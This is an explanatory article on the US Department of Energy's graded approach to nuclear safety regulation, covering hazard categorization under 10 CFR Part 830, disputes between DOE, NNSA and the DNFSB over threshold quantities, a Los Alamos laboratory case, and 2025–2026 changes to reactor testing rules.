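# The Graded Approach: Matching Safety Rigor to Hazard in Research Organizations

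## The rule and the terms it depends on

The graded approach is a principle of safety regulation that matches the amount of analysis, documentation and control a piece of work receives to its complexity and the harm it could do. The US Department of Energy (DOE), whose sites include national laboratories and the plants that build and maintain nuclear weapons, legally requires the contractors that run its nuclear facilities to follow this principle. The requirement is in DOE's nuclear safety regulation, Part 830 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 830).

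Research organizations need a graded approach because the hazards of their work vary widely. One laboratory may run a test reactor, cut up irradiated fuel behind thick shielding, and calibrate radiation meters with a sealed source the size of a pill. If its engineers analyzed the calibration work the way they analyze the reactor, they would spend months on paperwork that protects almost nobody, and the reactor would get less of their time. If they analyzed nothing, they would learn which work was dangerous only when accidents happened. So they rank the work by hazard and match their effort to the rank. DOE gave much the same reason for amending the rule in 2020, saying that less time on redundant and administrative tasks leaves more for the higher hazards. The ranking is the weak point because reviewers look least at work ranked low, so a mistake there can last a long time.

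### Who owns, who operates and who advises

Contractors run many of DOE's facilities under its oversight, and DOE runs others itself, according to the preamble to the current rule, DOE's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020). The contractor writes the safety documents, and DOE reviews and approves them. DOE can also fine a contractor that breaks nuclear safety requirements. In civilian nuclear power, a utility operates the plant and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates it, whereas at DOE one cabinet secretary is responsible for both operation and regulation. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal agency that advises DOE, describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" in its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026).

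DNFSB provides limited outside oversight of DOE. It was created in 1988 and has a chair and four members when all seats are filled (DNFSB, 2026, notes to the accounts). It covers only defense facilities, about 100 at 10 active sites, and no other federal agency independently oversees their safety, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. DNFSB cannot write rules for DOE or penalize it. According to GAO, DNFSB's influence comes from publishing its recommendations for public comment and from the Secretary's duty to answer them in writing. DNFSB also reports every year to congressional committees on the problems that remain.

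The board has lost much of that influence since 2025. It has had no quorum since 31 January of that year, after its chair, Joyce Connery, retired, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. A quorum is three members, and after a year without one the board can no longer issue formal recommendations, as The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, explained in October 2025. By July 2026 Patricia Lee was the only member left, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported. DNFSB's technical staff continue their oversight, but their access to DOE information is now in dispute. In January 2026 DNFSB told Congress that DOE was slow to answer some requests but had formally refused none. In her letter of 10 July, Lee (2026) counted eight explicit refusals. According to the summary of the letter in *Here's why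 a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), the refusals concern unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities, and operational databases. Without the schedules, DNFSB has trouble judging whether a contractor has classified the right work as hazardous.

### Units and documents

A curie is a unit of radioactivity equal to 37 billion atomic decays per second, about what one gram of radium gives off. A rem is a unit of dose to a person, which is the energy the body absorbs, weighted for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. One hundred rem make one sievert, the international unit. The average American receives roughly 0.6 rem a year from natural background and medical scans.

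The dose in rem from a curie of radioactive material depends on the substance and on how it enters the body. An inhaled curie of plutonium-239 gives a dose on the order of a million times larger than a curie of tritium (radioactive hydrogen) in water vapor. DOE therefore sets a separate threshold quantity for each radioactive substance, the amount at which a facility enters a given hazard category.

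Part 830 applies to nuclear facilities, which the rule defines broadly in section 830.3, reproduced by FindLaw. The definition covers every reactor run by or for DOE, and any other facility, activity or operation with radioactive or fissionable material in a form and quantity that could create a nuclear hazard for workers, the public or the environment. It excludes accelerators and incidental uses of radiation, such as calibration sources, radioactive sources in research and analytical laboratories, electron microscopes and X-ray machines. Much laboratory work therefore falls outside Part 830 before any grading begins, and comes under DOE's separate rules on radiation protection and worker safety.

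For the remaining facilities that pose enough hazard, the central document is the documented safety analysis. In it, the contractor describes the extent to which the facility can operate safely and the conditions, boundaries and hazard controls this requires. The analysis must cover chemical and other nonradiological hazards as well as radiation, though DOE can impose fines only where nuclear safety is at stake. Grading is most visible in its length. The *General Statement of Safety Basis Policy*, Appendix A to the rule's safety basis requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a short, mostly qualitative analysis for a simple, low-hazard facility and calls for an elaborate, more quantitative one for a complex, high-hazard facility.

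Technical safety requirements are the binding limits and controls derived from this analysis. They might cap the amount of plutonium in a room, set the minimum airflow through a glovebox, or specify how often someone tests an alarm. Some are safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that guard against an uncontrolled release. If a facility exceeds a safety limit, the operators must bring the facility to a safe and stable condition, and the contractor needs DOE's authorization to restart. The documented safety analysis and the hazard controls together make up the facility's safety basis.

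### Seven factors, not all of them about hazard

Under section 830.3, a contractor follows the graded approach when the analysis, paperwork and practical steps it uses to meet a requirement are "commensurate with" seven factors. The table lists these factors in the rule's order. The examples do not come from DOE.

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Relative importance to safety, safeguards (guarding and accounting for nuclear material) and security | Filters that hold back plutonium dust get more testing and fuller records than the office air conditioning. |
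| Magnitude of any hazard involved | A vault with kilograms of plutonium gets a longer accident analysis than a bench with a few micrograms. |
| Life cycle stage of the facility | A reactor that has shut down for good and given up its fuel no longer needs an analysis of accidents at full power. |
| Programmatic mission of the facility | The only plant that makes a certain weapon part and a workshop that trains students may hold the same material and still get different treatment. |
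| Particular characteristics of the facility | A building beside the site fence needs more work on doses to the public than an identical one ten miles inside. |
| Relative importance of radiological and nonradiological hazards | Where workers handle uranium hexafluoride, the toxic acid that it forms in moist air may deserve more pages than the radiation. |
| Any other relevant factor | A crew doing an operation for the first time may need more review than one with ten years of practice. |

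The magnitude of the hazard and the weighing of radiation against chemical and other dangers are both measures of hazard. Importance to safety is close to one, since it depends on how much a filter or a procedure limits harm. Life cycle stage and particular characteristics sometimes bear on hazard. For example, distance to the fence changes who gets hurt, but an awkward floor plan may only change how long the analysis takes.

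Programmatic mission does not measure hazard. A gram of plutonium is equally dangerous whether or not the country needs the program that uses it. The regulation also does not specify whether a vital mission justifies more analysis, because an accident would stop it, or less, because analysis delays it. A contractor behind schedule has an obvious reason to choose the second interpretation.

The definition contains no weights or formula, so two competent engineers can apply it to the same building and reach different answers. Section 830.3 limits their discretion by defining a hazard as a source of danger "without regard to the likelihood or credibility of accident scenarios" or to measures that would reduce the consequences. A contractor therefore cannot lower the magnitude of a hazard by arguing that an accident is unlikely, but may be able to make the same argument under the open-ended last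 factor.

DOE's wording also varies. *Graded Approach*, an entry in DOE's directives glossary, collects several definitions. One describes a "risk-based approach" to the consequences of hazards. Another lists six factors, keeping programmatic mission but omitting the weighing of radiological against other hazards. The definition for accelerators calls only for an "appropriate level" of analysis and lists no factors.

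DOE limits this kind of judgment by prescribing the method for ranking nuclear facilities by their possible consequences. The hazard categories run from HC-1 (off site) through HC-2 (on site) and HC-3 (local) to below HC-3. Commenters asked why this method was compulsory when contractors could choose among several for the rest of the safety analysis. DOE answered in *Nuclear Safety Management* (2001), the preamble to that year's final rule, that it wanted contractors to be consistent. Only facilities in HC-1 to HC-3 need a safety basis. The seven factors therefore apply mostly within a category. They help decide how thorough the analysis of an HC-2 building will be, but not whether it needs one.

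Adams, in *The Application of a Graded Approach*, describes how the NRC also grades the research reactors it licenses, mainly by thermal power. Reactors of 2 megawatts or more normally get two weeks of on-site inspection a year, and smaller ones get one week. The threshold has a physical basis, since at about 2 megawatts air alone may no longer keep the fuel cool enough after a complete loss of water.

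### What contractors must grade, and what they may not

The first of the two sentences in Section 830.7, *Graded approach* (2020), of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a contractor, where appropriate, to use a graded approach to implement Part 830, document the basis for it, and submit that documentation to DOE. Because grading is required, a contractor who analyzes a trivial hazard too heavily has, at least on paper, failed to meet the standard, just as one who does too little about a serious hazard has. The phrase "where appropriate" weakens this requirement somewhat, since someone has to decide when grading is appropriate.

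DOE can review and challenge the written basis for grading. When contractors asked in 2001 where to put it, DOE replied that it expected the justification in the graded document itself, and that the officials with authority to approve the document would review the grading along with it. According to the appendix in the Code of Federal Regulations, once DOE has approved a safety basis, it will not take enforcement action over the documents unless the information behind them is incomplete or inaccurate. Enforcement then concentrates on whether the contractor does the work as the safety basis describes. DOE can reopen a safety basis at any time, but the natural time to catch an analysis that is too thin is before approval.

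The other sentence of section 830.7 bars contractors from grading two things. The first is the implementation of technical safety requirements. DOE reasoned in 2001 that these already state the limits and actions a specific facility needs, so a contractor cannot use the graded approach to justify different ones. If the limit for a room is 100 grams, a contractor may not accept 110 on the grounds that the building is low hazard. The second is the unreviewed safety question (USQ) process, which checks whether a change or a new finding goes beyond what DOE has already approved. DOE called grading "not appropriate" there, with little explanation. The likely reason is that grading would let a contractor choose how hard to look for reasons to ask DOE's permission. Contractors may still grade quality assurance and the documented safety analysis itself.

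### From a 1992 order to the present text

The system began as a matter of contract, since a DOE order binds a contractor only if the contract includes it or the contractor adopts it. DOE Order 5480.23 of 1992, *Nuclear Safety Analysis Reports*, required an evaluation of unmitigated consequences, the harm an accident could do if no protective control worked. A DOE standard that cites the order already lists the three hazard categories in use today. DOE-STD-1027-92, the numerical standard for assigning them, was written for complying with the order, according to its full title in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). DOE's *Definitions*, from a 1995 handbook, gives a list of graded-approach factors that begins with the same ones as the present rule.

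A regulation has a broader reach, and DOE had been working on one since December 1991, when it proposed Part 830 in response to outside assessments by the National Academy of Sciences and to the Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988. The act renewed the federal indemnity for nuclear accidents and gave DOE the power to fine the contractors it indemnified. The general provisions and the quality assurance requirements came into force first, after a final rule of April 1994. DOE published the safety basis requirements as an interim rule in October 2000. More than 30 parties commented, most of them DOE contractors, and the final rule of 10 January 2001 added the sentence that bars grading in the two places.

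The October 2020 amendments were narrower. DOE revised the definition of an unreviewed safety question (USQ) and stopped requiring its own approval of each annual update to a documented safety analysis. Some commenters objected that this put more weight on the USQ process, and DOE agreed but said the effect was intentional. DOE also dropped a proposal to add "or successor document" after the name of the 1992 categorization standard. Commenters had feared that the added words would let DOE change the method without public comment. The regulation therefore still refers to the 1992 standard, as amended by a 1997 change notice.

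That text is essentially unchanged. A list that DNFSB issued in February 2026 dates the last issue of Part 830 to 19 October 2020, and a copy of the appendix from 6 August 2026 was the same on the points described here. DOE has also exempted Part 830 from the expiry dates it is attaching to other rules under an executive order. DOE's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), published in May, leaves it out because the Price-Anderson indemnity depends on it and because a possible expiry date could have "a chilling effect on the market".

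## How a category can be lowered, and the dispute over the thresholds

A contractor assigns a hazard category in two steps. The first step is initial categorization, in which the contractor divides the largest amount of each radioactive substance the facility may hold by that substance's threshold quantity and adds up the results. If this sum of ratios reaches 1 with the HC-2 thresholds, the facility starts in HC-2. If it reaches 1 only with the lower HC-3 thresholds, the facility starts in HC-3. A facility with enough plutonium or enriched uranium for an accidental nuclear chain reaction (a criticality accident) also starts in HC-2, unless the contractor can show that a chain reaction is impossible.

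This count is deliberately crude. For HC-2, it treats plutonium powder in an open tray the same as a solid plutonium ingot. The second step, final categorization, corrects for such differences after the contractor has analyzed what could go wrong, and can lower a facility's category. The Department of Energy's technical standard *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) contains the current rules for this step.

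In final categorization the contractor may consider the amount of material, its form and location, how easily it disperses, and what fires, explosions or other sources of energy could act on it. The contractor may not count on ventilation, sprinklers or any other safety system, because the category has to reflect the unmitigated consequence. It may dismiss an operating accident only if the accident is physically impossible or would take a long series of unlikely mistakes that nobody had a reason to make. DOE also warns against using a low probability, such as one in a million per year, as an absolute cutoff.

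That leaves three main ways to lower a category. The contractor can argue that less material would escape, divide the facility into independent parts, or leave some of the material out of the count.

### A smaller release fraction

Each threshold assumes a release fraction, the share of the material that escapes in an accident. If the contractor can justify a smaller share, the threshold rises in proportion:

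revised threshold = original threshold × (default release fraction ÷ justified release fraction)

DOE's example is phosphorus-32, a radioactive tracer. The default release fraction is 0.5, because phosphorus can burn. For a solid or a water solution, 0.01 may be more appropriate, which would raise the HC-3 threshold from 12 curies to 12 × (0.5 ÷ 0.01) = 600 curies. (The 12 is rounded from the 11.3 curies in DOE's table, which would give 565.) A laboratory with 100 curies in solution would therefore start in HC-3 and drop below it with the lower fraction. This case is realistic because DOE describes phosphoric acid solution as the normal form in research.

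Revising the release fraction can raise an HC-3 threshold only up to a limit. DOE calculates the threshold separately for several ways a person could receive a dose, including breathing the material, eating contaminated vegetables and standing near the source, and uses the lowest result. The release fraction affects the dose from breathing and food but not the dose received directly from the source, so the contractor must compare its revised figure with the direct-exposure figure and use the lower one. For cobalt-60, a strong gamma emitter, direct exposure already sets the HC-3 threshold at 290 curies, so proving that all the cobalt was solid metal would not raise it.

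Contractors have not always had clear permission to do this for HC-3. The 1992 version of the standard explained how to adjust thresholds for facilities that started in HC-2 but not for those that started in HC-3. In October 2011 DOE's acting general counsel called this gap a "non-preclusive omission", meaning that the standard neither authorized nor forbade the adjustment. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, then issued instructions for making the adjustment. The current edition is *Guidance on Using Release Fraction and Modern Dosimetric Information* (2014).

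### Independent segments

A contractor can also split a facility into segments and categorize each one separately. Suppose two laboratories in one building each hold 60 percent of the HC-3 threshold. Their combined sum of ratios is 1.2, which makes the building HC-3. If the contractor categorizes them separately, each has a sum of 0.6 and falls below HC-3, although nobody has moved any material.

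DOE therefore requires evidence that one accident could not involve both segments. A simple argument is enough at initial categorization only if the segments are physically separate, as two buildings would be. They cannot share ventilation or process piping, and a fire in one must not be able to bring down the other. If the segments share a building, the contractor must use formal analysis during final categorization to show that material in one cannot interact with material in the other.

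DOE weakens the test with one exception. Two segments still count as independent even if an external event, such as an earthquake, damages both and their plumes mix outside. A person downwind could then inhale material from both laboratories and receive a larger dose than either category implies.

### Sealed sources and certified packages

The third method is to exclude material that is in a strong container. A contractor may leave out sealed sources, which are capsules of radioactive material, if they pass recognized tests for impact and heat. It must keep records for each capsule, run a program to control the sources, and have procedures for leaks. It may also leave out material in Type B packages, which are shipping containers built to withstand severe transport accidents, as long as the packages stay closed and have a current certificate that covers their contents. Some commercial products,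 such as intact smoke detectors, are exempt too. None of these exclusions applies to the separate check for a possible chain reaction.

A package that passes a transport test may still fail in a particular building. DOE recommends that contractors count the material in a container if the building has hazards the container was not designed for, and that they confirm in final categorization that the container would survive. But a building can fall below HC-3 at the first step because its contractor left the containers' contents out of the count, and DOE's standard then ends the process without a final categorization.

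DNFSB's staff identified this gap in a review that Summers (2021), then the board's acting chairman, sent to the Secretary of Energy. They suggested reversing the order, so that contractors would count all the containers first and exclude a container only after showing that it would survive every accident scenario. DOE's standard already partly addresses the problem, since another passage makes an exception for facilities that need a final categorization to justify an exclusion. The two passages conflict, so a contractor can follow whichever is more convenient.

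### When DOE must approve, and why categories fall more easily than they rise

DOE must review and approve any downgrade to below HC-3. This is the most consequential move because it ends the need for a safety basis. The DOE standard does not mention a separate approval for a move from HC-2 to HC-3, but an HC-3 facility still needs a documented safety analysis, so DOE reviewers can question the new category when the contractor submits the analysis. The approval rule also appears not to cover facilities that start below HC-3 because of excluded containers, since they were never downgraded.

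Accidents can also be worse than the thresholds assume. For most solids, powders and liquids, including plutonium, DOE uses an HC-2 release fraction of 0.001. It acknowledges that some accidents with powders and liquids release a much larger share, but reasons that no single accident is likely to affect all the material in a building. The fraction works as an average for a large building with varied contents, but less well for a small one where most of the material is powder in one room.

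In such a case the contractor ought to raise the category, but DOE's rules on doing so are less strict. According to DNFSB's staff, the 1992 standard does not address raising the category of a facility that starts in HC-3 or below. The 2018 standard says only that contractors "should" do it, which DOE defines as a recommendation. That recommendation also has no effect on a facility that starts below HC-3 and never reaches final categorization. The staff listed ten places where they thought DOE needed to write "shall" instead of "should", including the advice that facilities below HC-3 have controls to keep them there.

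NNSA's guidance is more cautious on this point. It recommends a final categorization even for facilities that start below HC-3, if something in the building could cause a larger release than the thresholds assume. DNFSB still criticized this guidance most strongly, because of the thresholds in it.

### Three documents, three sets of thresholds

Part 830 requires contractors to categorize facilities "consistent with" the 1992 standard. DOE interprets this to mean that a contractor may use a different document if the method is fundamentally the same. By January 2021, DOE accepted the 1992 standard, the NNSA guidance, and the 2018 standard. The NNSA guidance applies only to final categorization, so the initial count still follows the 1992 standard.

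The table shows the amount at which a facility enters HC-2 under each document. The 1992 figures come from a comparison in the NNSA guidance.

| Substance | 1992 standard | NNSA guidance | 2018 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 170 g | 690 g | 228 g |
| Uranium-235 | 110 tonnes | 1,210 tonnes | 441 tonnes |
| Plutonium-238 | 3.6 g | 10.3 g | 4.3 g |
| Plutonium-239 | 900 g | 2,610 g | 1,090 g |

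For these four substances, a facility can hold two to three times as much under the NNSA guidance as under the 2018 standard and still be HC-3. A building with 2,000 grams of plutonium-239 would be HC-2 under either DOE standard but HC-3 under NNSA's guidance. The category matters because Part 830 lets contractors simplify parts of the documented safety analysis for an HC-3 facility. DNFSB's staff warned that a simplified analysis could miss hazards and the controls they require.

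For plutonium-239 and uranium-235, the difference between the thresholds matters only where a chain reaction is impossible. Otherwise much smaller amounts, such as 450 grams of plutonium-239 in a water solution, put the facility in HC-2 under any of the documents. A plutonium facility therefore benefits from NNSA's higher threshold only if its contractor has already shown that a chain reaction is impossible. DNFSB's staff also found DOE's guidance on how to show this thin, because it lets contractors rely on the "nature of the process" without substantively defining the phrase.

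### Rerunning the plutonium calculation

DNFSB's staff attributed the gap between the two newer documents to one assumption, which a short calculation can test. The HC-2 threshold is the amount whose release would give 1 rem to a person just under 300 meters away. For plutonium, nearly all of that dose comes from inhalation, so the threshold in curies is 1 divided by the product of these numbers:

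- the release fraction, 0.001
- a dilution factor for the plume, 0.0001 seconds per cubic meter
- the breathing rate, 0.00033333 cubic meters per second
- the dose coefficient, which is the dose in sieverts from inhaling one becquerel (one atomic decay per second)
- 3.7 trillion, which converts sieverts per becquerel into rem per curie

DOE and NNSA use the same values for everything except the dose coefficient, which accounts for the whole difference between their thresholds. The other values multiply to 123.3, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (123.3 × dose coefficient). A coefficient of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ gives 67.6 curies, the 2018 threshold for plutonium-239. A coefficient of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ gives 162 curies, the NNSA threshold.

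The two coefficients differ because they assume different lung absorption classes, which describe how fast a chemical form of a substance passes from the lungs into the blood. For each substance, DOE used the class that gives the highest dose. NNSA used the default that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for particles "when no specific information is available". DNFSB's staff objected that DOE does have specific information, because it knows what its facilities contain.

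Their example was uranium, for which the default assumes medium absorption. Uranium dioxide dissolves very slowly and gives a higher dose per curie. DOE keeps it at several facilities, so a contractor that used the NNSA thresholds there could put a facility in too low a category. The argument is weaker for plutonium, because its more soluble forms give the higher dose. Plutonium dioxide dissolves slowly too, so NNSA's default may be cautious enough for a vault of plutonium oxide, though not for a tank of plutonium solution.

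DOE officials told the staff that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) thresholds were only for final categorization, where analysts could adjust them. The staff replied that the NNSA guidance provides for adjusting the release fraction but contains no instruction to check the absorption class. The text of the guidance supports the staff, since it mentions chemical form only as a reason to change the release fraction.

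The 2018 standard is closer to NNSA's position than the thresholds suggest. In a footnote, DOE allows a contractor to use the default absorption class in final categorization where the form of the material makes it appropriate, so both documents can lead to a threshold of 162 curies for the same plutonium. The 2018 standard makes the contractor start from the worst case and justify the higher threshold, while NNSA's guidance starts with the higher threshold and doesn't require anyone to check that the default class suits the material.

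The legal question is whether the absorption class is part of the method or only an input. NNSA said it had kept the 1992 method and updated the data. DNFSB's staff treated the choice of the worst class as part of the method and concluded that NNSA's guidance was inconsistent with Part 830. The staff's reading is more convincing, because choosing the worst case is a decision about how cautious to be, and no new measurement required NNSA to change it.

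The thresholds for tritium did not come from the formula. NNSA concluded that the 1992 HC-2 threshold of 30 grams was probably set by consensus, taking operational needs into account. When NNSA ran the formula, assuming that half the tritium would escape, it got 62.4 grams. A group of DOE tritium specialists preferred to keep 30, and NNSA did. If all the tritium escaped, as DOE assumes for gases in the 2018 standard, the formula would give 31.2 grams, close to the existing threshold.

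### The missing organ doses

DNFSB's second major criticism concerned HC-3, where the two newer documents nearly agree with each other but differ from the 1992 standard. DOE based its 1992 HC-3 thresholds on calculations by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For each substance, EPA had found the smallest release that would give a person either 0.5 rem to the whole body or 5 rem to a single organ. DOE multiplied EPA's results by 20, so its thresholds corresponded to 10 rem to the whole body or 100 rem to an organ, whichever took less material.

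The 1992 standard mentioned only the 10 rem whole-body dose. This did no harm at the time because DOE had copied EPA's numbers, which already accounted for organ doses. When NNSA and later DOE recalculated the thresholds from scratch, they followed the written description and left the organ doses out. DNFSB's staff found that this raised the HC-3 thresholds for many substances. Plutonium is affected because it collects in bone, and the bone dose reaches its limit before the whole-body dose does.

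For plutonium-239, the HC-3 threshold rose from 8.4 grams in 1992 to 38.6 grams in NNSA's guidance and 38.2 grams in the 2018 standard. This change may matter more than the one at HC-2, because it affects which facilities need a safety basis at all.

### A laboratory building at Los Alamos

The higher HC-3 threshold directly affected Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which makes and studies plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. In the early 2000s NNSA planned two buildings to replace an old laboratory where staff analyzed plutonium samples. It built the first, the Radiological Laboratory/Utility/Office Building, as a facility below HC-3. It delayed and then canceled the second, which was planned as an HC-2 facility for the more hazardous work. By 2015 NNSA was considering how to do the sample analysis in the first building and in PF-4, Los Alamos's existing HC-2 plutonium facility.

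By then the first building's plutonium limit had risen from 8.4 to 38.6 grams under the new threshold NNSA had adopted, with no change to the building's category. In *EA-2052*, a summary of the building's environmental assessment, the Department of Energy attributes the increase to a better understanding of dosimetry and revised accident release fractions. The department says 8.4 grams under the old calculation carries the same health risk as 38.6 grams under the new one.

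The claim of equal risk is doubtful, for the reason DNFSB's staff later gave. The old limit was the amount that would give 100 rem to bone, and the new one is the amount that would give 10 rem to the whole body. The two limits are based on different harms, so part of the increase comes from dropping the organ-dose criterion. Revised release fractions do not seem to explain the increase, since the 1992 and later HC-3 thresholds appear to use the same EPA figure for plutonium, 0.001. Better dosimetry probably accounts for some of it, but neither *EA-2052* nor the DNFSB letter separates that share from the effect of dropping the organ doses.

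NNSA then proposed to make the building an HC-3 facility with a limit of 400 grams of plutonium-239 equivalent. This unit expresses an amount of radioactive material as the mass of plutonium-239 that would give the same inhaled dose. NNSA described 400 grams as 15 percent of the 2,610 grams allowed in an HC-3 facility. The share would be 37 percent under the 2018 standard's threshold and 44 percent under the 1992 threshold. The building would be HC-3 under all three documents, so this step did not depend on the disputed absorption class.

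The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) approved the change in July 2018 in its *Finding of No Significant Impact for the Environmental Assessment of Proposed Changes*. Its main practical argument was that doing more work in the newer building would require fewer modifications inside PF-4, where workers would have to handle contaminated equipment. It estimated that the workers making the modifications would receive a combined dose of about 200 person-rem (the sum of their individual doses), compared with 253 if the newer building stayed below HC-3. It acknowledged that the risk from accidents in the newer building could increase, but expected none of the accidents it evaluated to cause cancer deaths among people within 50 miles.

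The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) received comments from 43 people and organizations. Some opposed making more plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. Others questioned safety at Los Alamos, including whether the building could withstand an earthquake. Some also accused NNSA of splitting a large project into small parts so that each would look insignificant, a practice environmental law calls segmentation. NNSA answered the comments in its final assessment and concluded that the change would have no significant impact.

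The building's history partly supports the last objection. Its plutonium limit rose from 8.4 to 400 grams, almost a 48-fold increase, with no change to its structure. The first increase, to 38.6 grams, is the more troubling one because it allowed more than four times as much plutonium without adding any safety basis requirement. The second, to 400 grams, also raised the building's category and so required a documented safety analysis, which is how the graded approach is supposed to work.

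### The request for a single standard

In 2006, DNFSB told DOE that the 1992 standard was unclear about sealed sources, criticality controls, and the technical basis for the thresholds. DOE issued supplementary guidance in 2007 and promised a full revision, which came out in 2018. The revision clarified several of these points but also added a third set of thresholds to the two already in use.

In February 2020 DNFSB issued Recommendation 2020-1, which asked DOE to amend Part 830 so that every contractor would use the same version of the standard. DOE's amendments that October did not do this. In the January 2021 letter, Summers advised DOE to stop using NNSA's guidance and to correct the 2018 standard. He also asked it to make sure that the new methods had not already put facilities at or below HC-3 in the wrong category.

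The last request would take the most work. DOE did not intend the 2018 standard to affect facilities that already had a category, so replacing NNSA's guidance with a corrected standard would not by itself identify buildings already in too low a category. Someone would have to repeat the calculation for each inventory.

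## What each category requires, and the 2025 and 2026 changes for experimental reactors

A facility's hazard category determines which safety duties its contractor has. Part 830 imposes the same basic duties for HC-1, HC-2 and HC-3 facilities, and the contractor grades how much work goes into each one. Most of these duties don't apply below HC-3. The table summarizes the differences, drawing mostly on the safety basis appendix in the Code of Federal Regulations. The readiness review requirement comes from a separate DOE order on starting up nuclear facilities.

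| Requirement | HC-1 | HC-2 | HC-3 | Below HC-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented safety analysis | Yes. For a reactor, normally in the format the NRC wrote for power plants | Yes, normally in the full format of DOE's own guide | Yes, but a simplified version is acceptable | No |
| Depth of hazard analysis | Elaborate and largely quantitative | Qualitative for every hazard, with dose calculations for the worst accidents | Qualitative | Only what other rules call for |
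| Technical safety requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly limits on the amount of material and safety programs | No |
| Who approves the safety basis | DOE | DOE | DOE | Nobody, since there is none |
| Readiness review before startup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not under DOE's startup order |

The HC-1 column describes a reactor because DOE puts its large reactors in that category, and few other facilities belong there.

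For a new facility, the contractor meets these duties in a fixed order. It first writes a preliminary documented safety analysis, which DOE must approve before the contractor buys components or begins construction. DOE can allow limited buying and building earlier if it decides that this would not harm public health and safety and is in DOE's best interests. The contractor then writes the final analysis and the technical safety requirements. DOE reviews them and explains its decision in a safety evaluation report, and the contractor must add any conditions from that report to its analysis. The last step is the readiness review, in which reviewers visit the finished facility to check that the equipment works and the operators know their procedures.

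### Grading inside a category

Two HC-2 buildings can need very different analyses. DOE-STD-3009, DOE's guide to writing documented safety analyses for nonreactor facilities, lets contractors choose a technique that fits the work. For a simple operation, such as storing sealed cans of plutonium oxide in a vault, a what-if checklist may be enough. A few people who know the vault go through a list of familiar hazards and ask what would happen if someone dropped a can, a forklift hit a rack, or a fire started next door. They write down the consequences and controls for each case.

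For complex chemistry, contractors use a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study, a systematic search for deviations from the intended process, because the process can go wrong in ways that nobody on the team would think to ask about. The team divides the process diagram into sections and applies guide words such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse" to the flow, temperature and pressure in each one. In a tank where workers dissolve plutonium in nitric acid, "more temperature" would prompt the team to ask what could overheat the tank, whether the liquid could boil over or react violently with stray solvent, and what would stop it. A team can finish a checklist for a vault in days, but a HAZOP study of a whole plant can take weeks or months.

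Neither technique requires the team to calculate doses. Under DOE-STD-3009, contractors calculate them only for the accidents with the most serious possible consequences. They compare 25 rem with the unmitigated dose to a person at the site boundary. If an accident could come close to 25 rem, the contractor must designate controls against it as "safety class", the grade with the strictest design and testing requirements. Two filters in the same building can therefore have different requirements.

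For an HC-3 facility other than a reactor, a contractor can use four of the guide's 17 chapters in simplified form. The contractor describes the facility, analyzes the hazards qualitatively, and explains the controls, which DOE expects to be mainly inventory limits and safety management programs, such as training and fire protection. This simplification is sensible because the limit on the amount of material keeps the possible harm local, but much then depends on whether the limit is right and whether people follow it.

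Contractors can also do less safety analysis for facilities that will soon close. DOE accepts an older, less demanding method if the facility will operate only briefly and has no remaining mission except cleanup. For some cleanup work outside permanent buildings, the contractor can base the analysis on the kind of site health and safety plan that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires at hazardous waste sites. The argument for doing less is that a long study of a building with one year left would cost a lot and protect people only briefly. But a short remaining life reduces the chance of an accident without reducing the harm it could do, since a vault that is about to close can still hold all its plutonium.

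### What still applies below HC-3

A contractor whose facility is below HC-3 must still follow Part 830's quality assurance requirements, which include training, procedures, inspections and correcting problems. It must also follow DOE's radiation protection rule (10 CFR Part 835), which limits a worker's dose to 5 rem a year, and DOE's worker safety rule (10 CFR Part 851), which covers chemicals, welding, construction and other ordinary industrial hazards.

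None of Subpart B, the safety basis part of Part 830, applies. The contractor needs no documented safety analysis, technical safety requirements or USQ process, and DOE writes no safety evaluation report. The documented safety analysis would also have covered chemical hazards, so in a laboratory with a little uranium and a lot of toxic gas, much of the remaining protection comes from the worker safety rule. That rule requires the contractor to submit its worker safety program to DOE for approval, so the program is one of the few safety documents DOE checks in advance at such a laboratory. In 2026 DOE stopped requiring that approval for one group of contractors.

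### A deadline and a new set of orders

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy*. He gave the Secretary of Energy 90 days to start revising rules and procedures so that the Department of Energy (DOE) could approve advanced reactors much faster. He also told the Secretary to create a pilot program for reactors outside the national laboratories and to approve at least three, with the goal of all three reaching criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026, according to DOE's *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026).

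The pilot program gave private companies a way to test reactors without an NRC license. DOE can authorize a reactor itself if a company builds it under contract with DOE and on its behalf. DOE chose 11 projects from 10 companies. Because these are not defense facilities, DNFSB does not oversee them, and DOE is the only safety regulator for the tests.

DOE left Part 830 unchanged but rewrote the internal orders that fill in the details, which it can change without public notice or comment. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed in January that DOE had shared the new orders with the companies but not with the public. NPR found that DOE had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the original text. The table lists the main changes NPR identified.

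| Subject | Earlier orders | Rewritten orders |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Seven directives of over 500 pages in total | One order of 23 pages |
| Radioactive waste | A separate 59-page manual | A 25-page order that includes some of the manual |
| Radioactive discharges to sewers outside federal ownership | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Protecting water from radioactive discharges | Best available technology | No such requirement |
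| Engineer responsible for each critical safety system | Required | Not required |
| Keeping doses as far below the limit as reasonable | Required | Removed |
| Worker dose that triggers an accident investigation | Lower | Higher |

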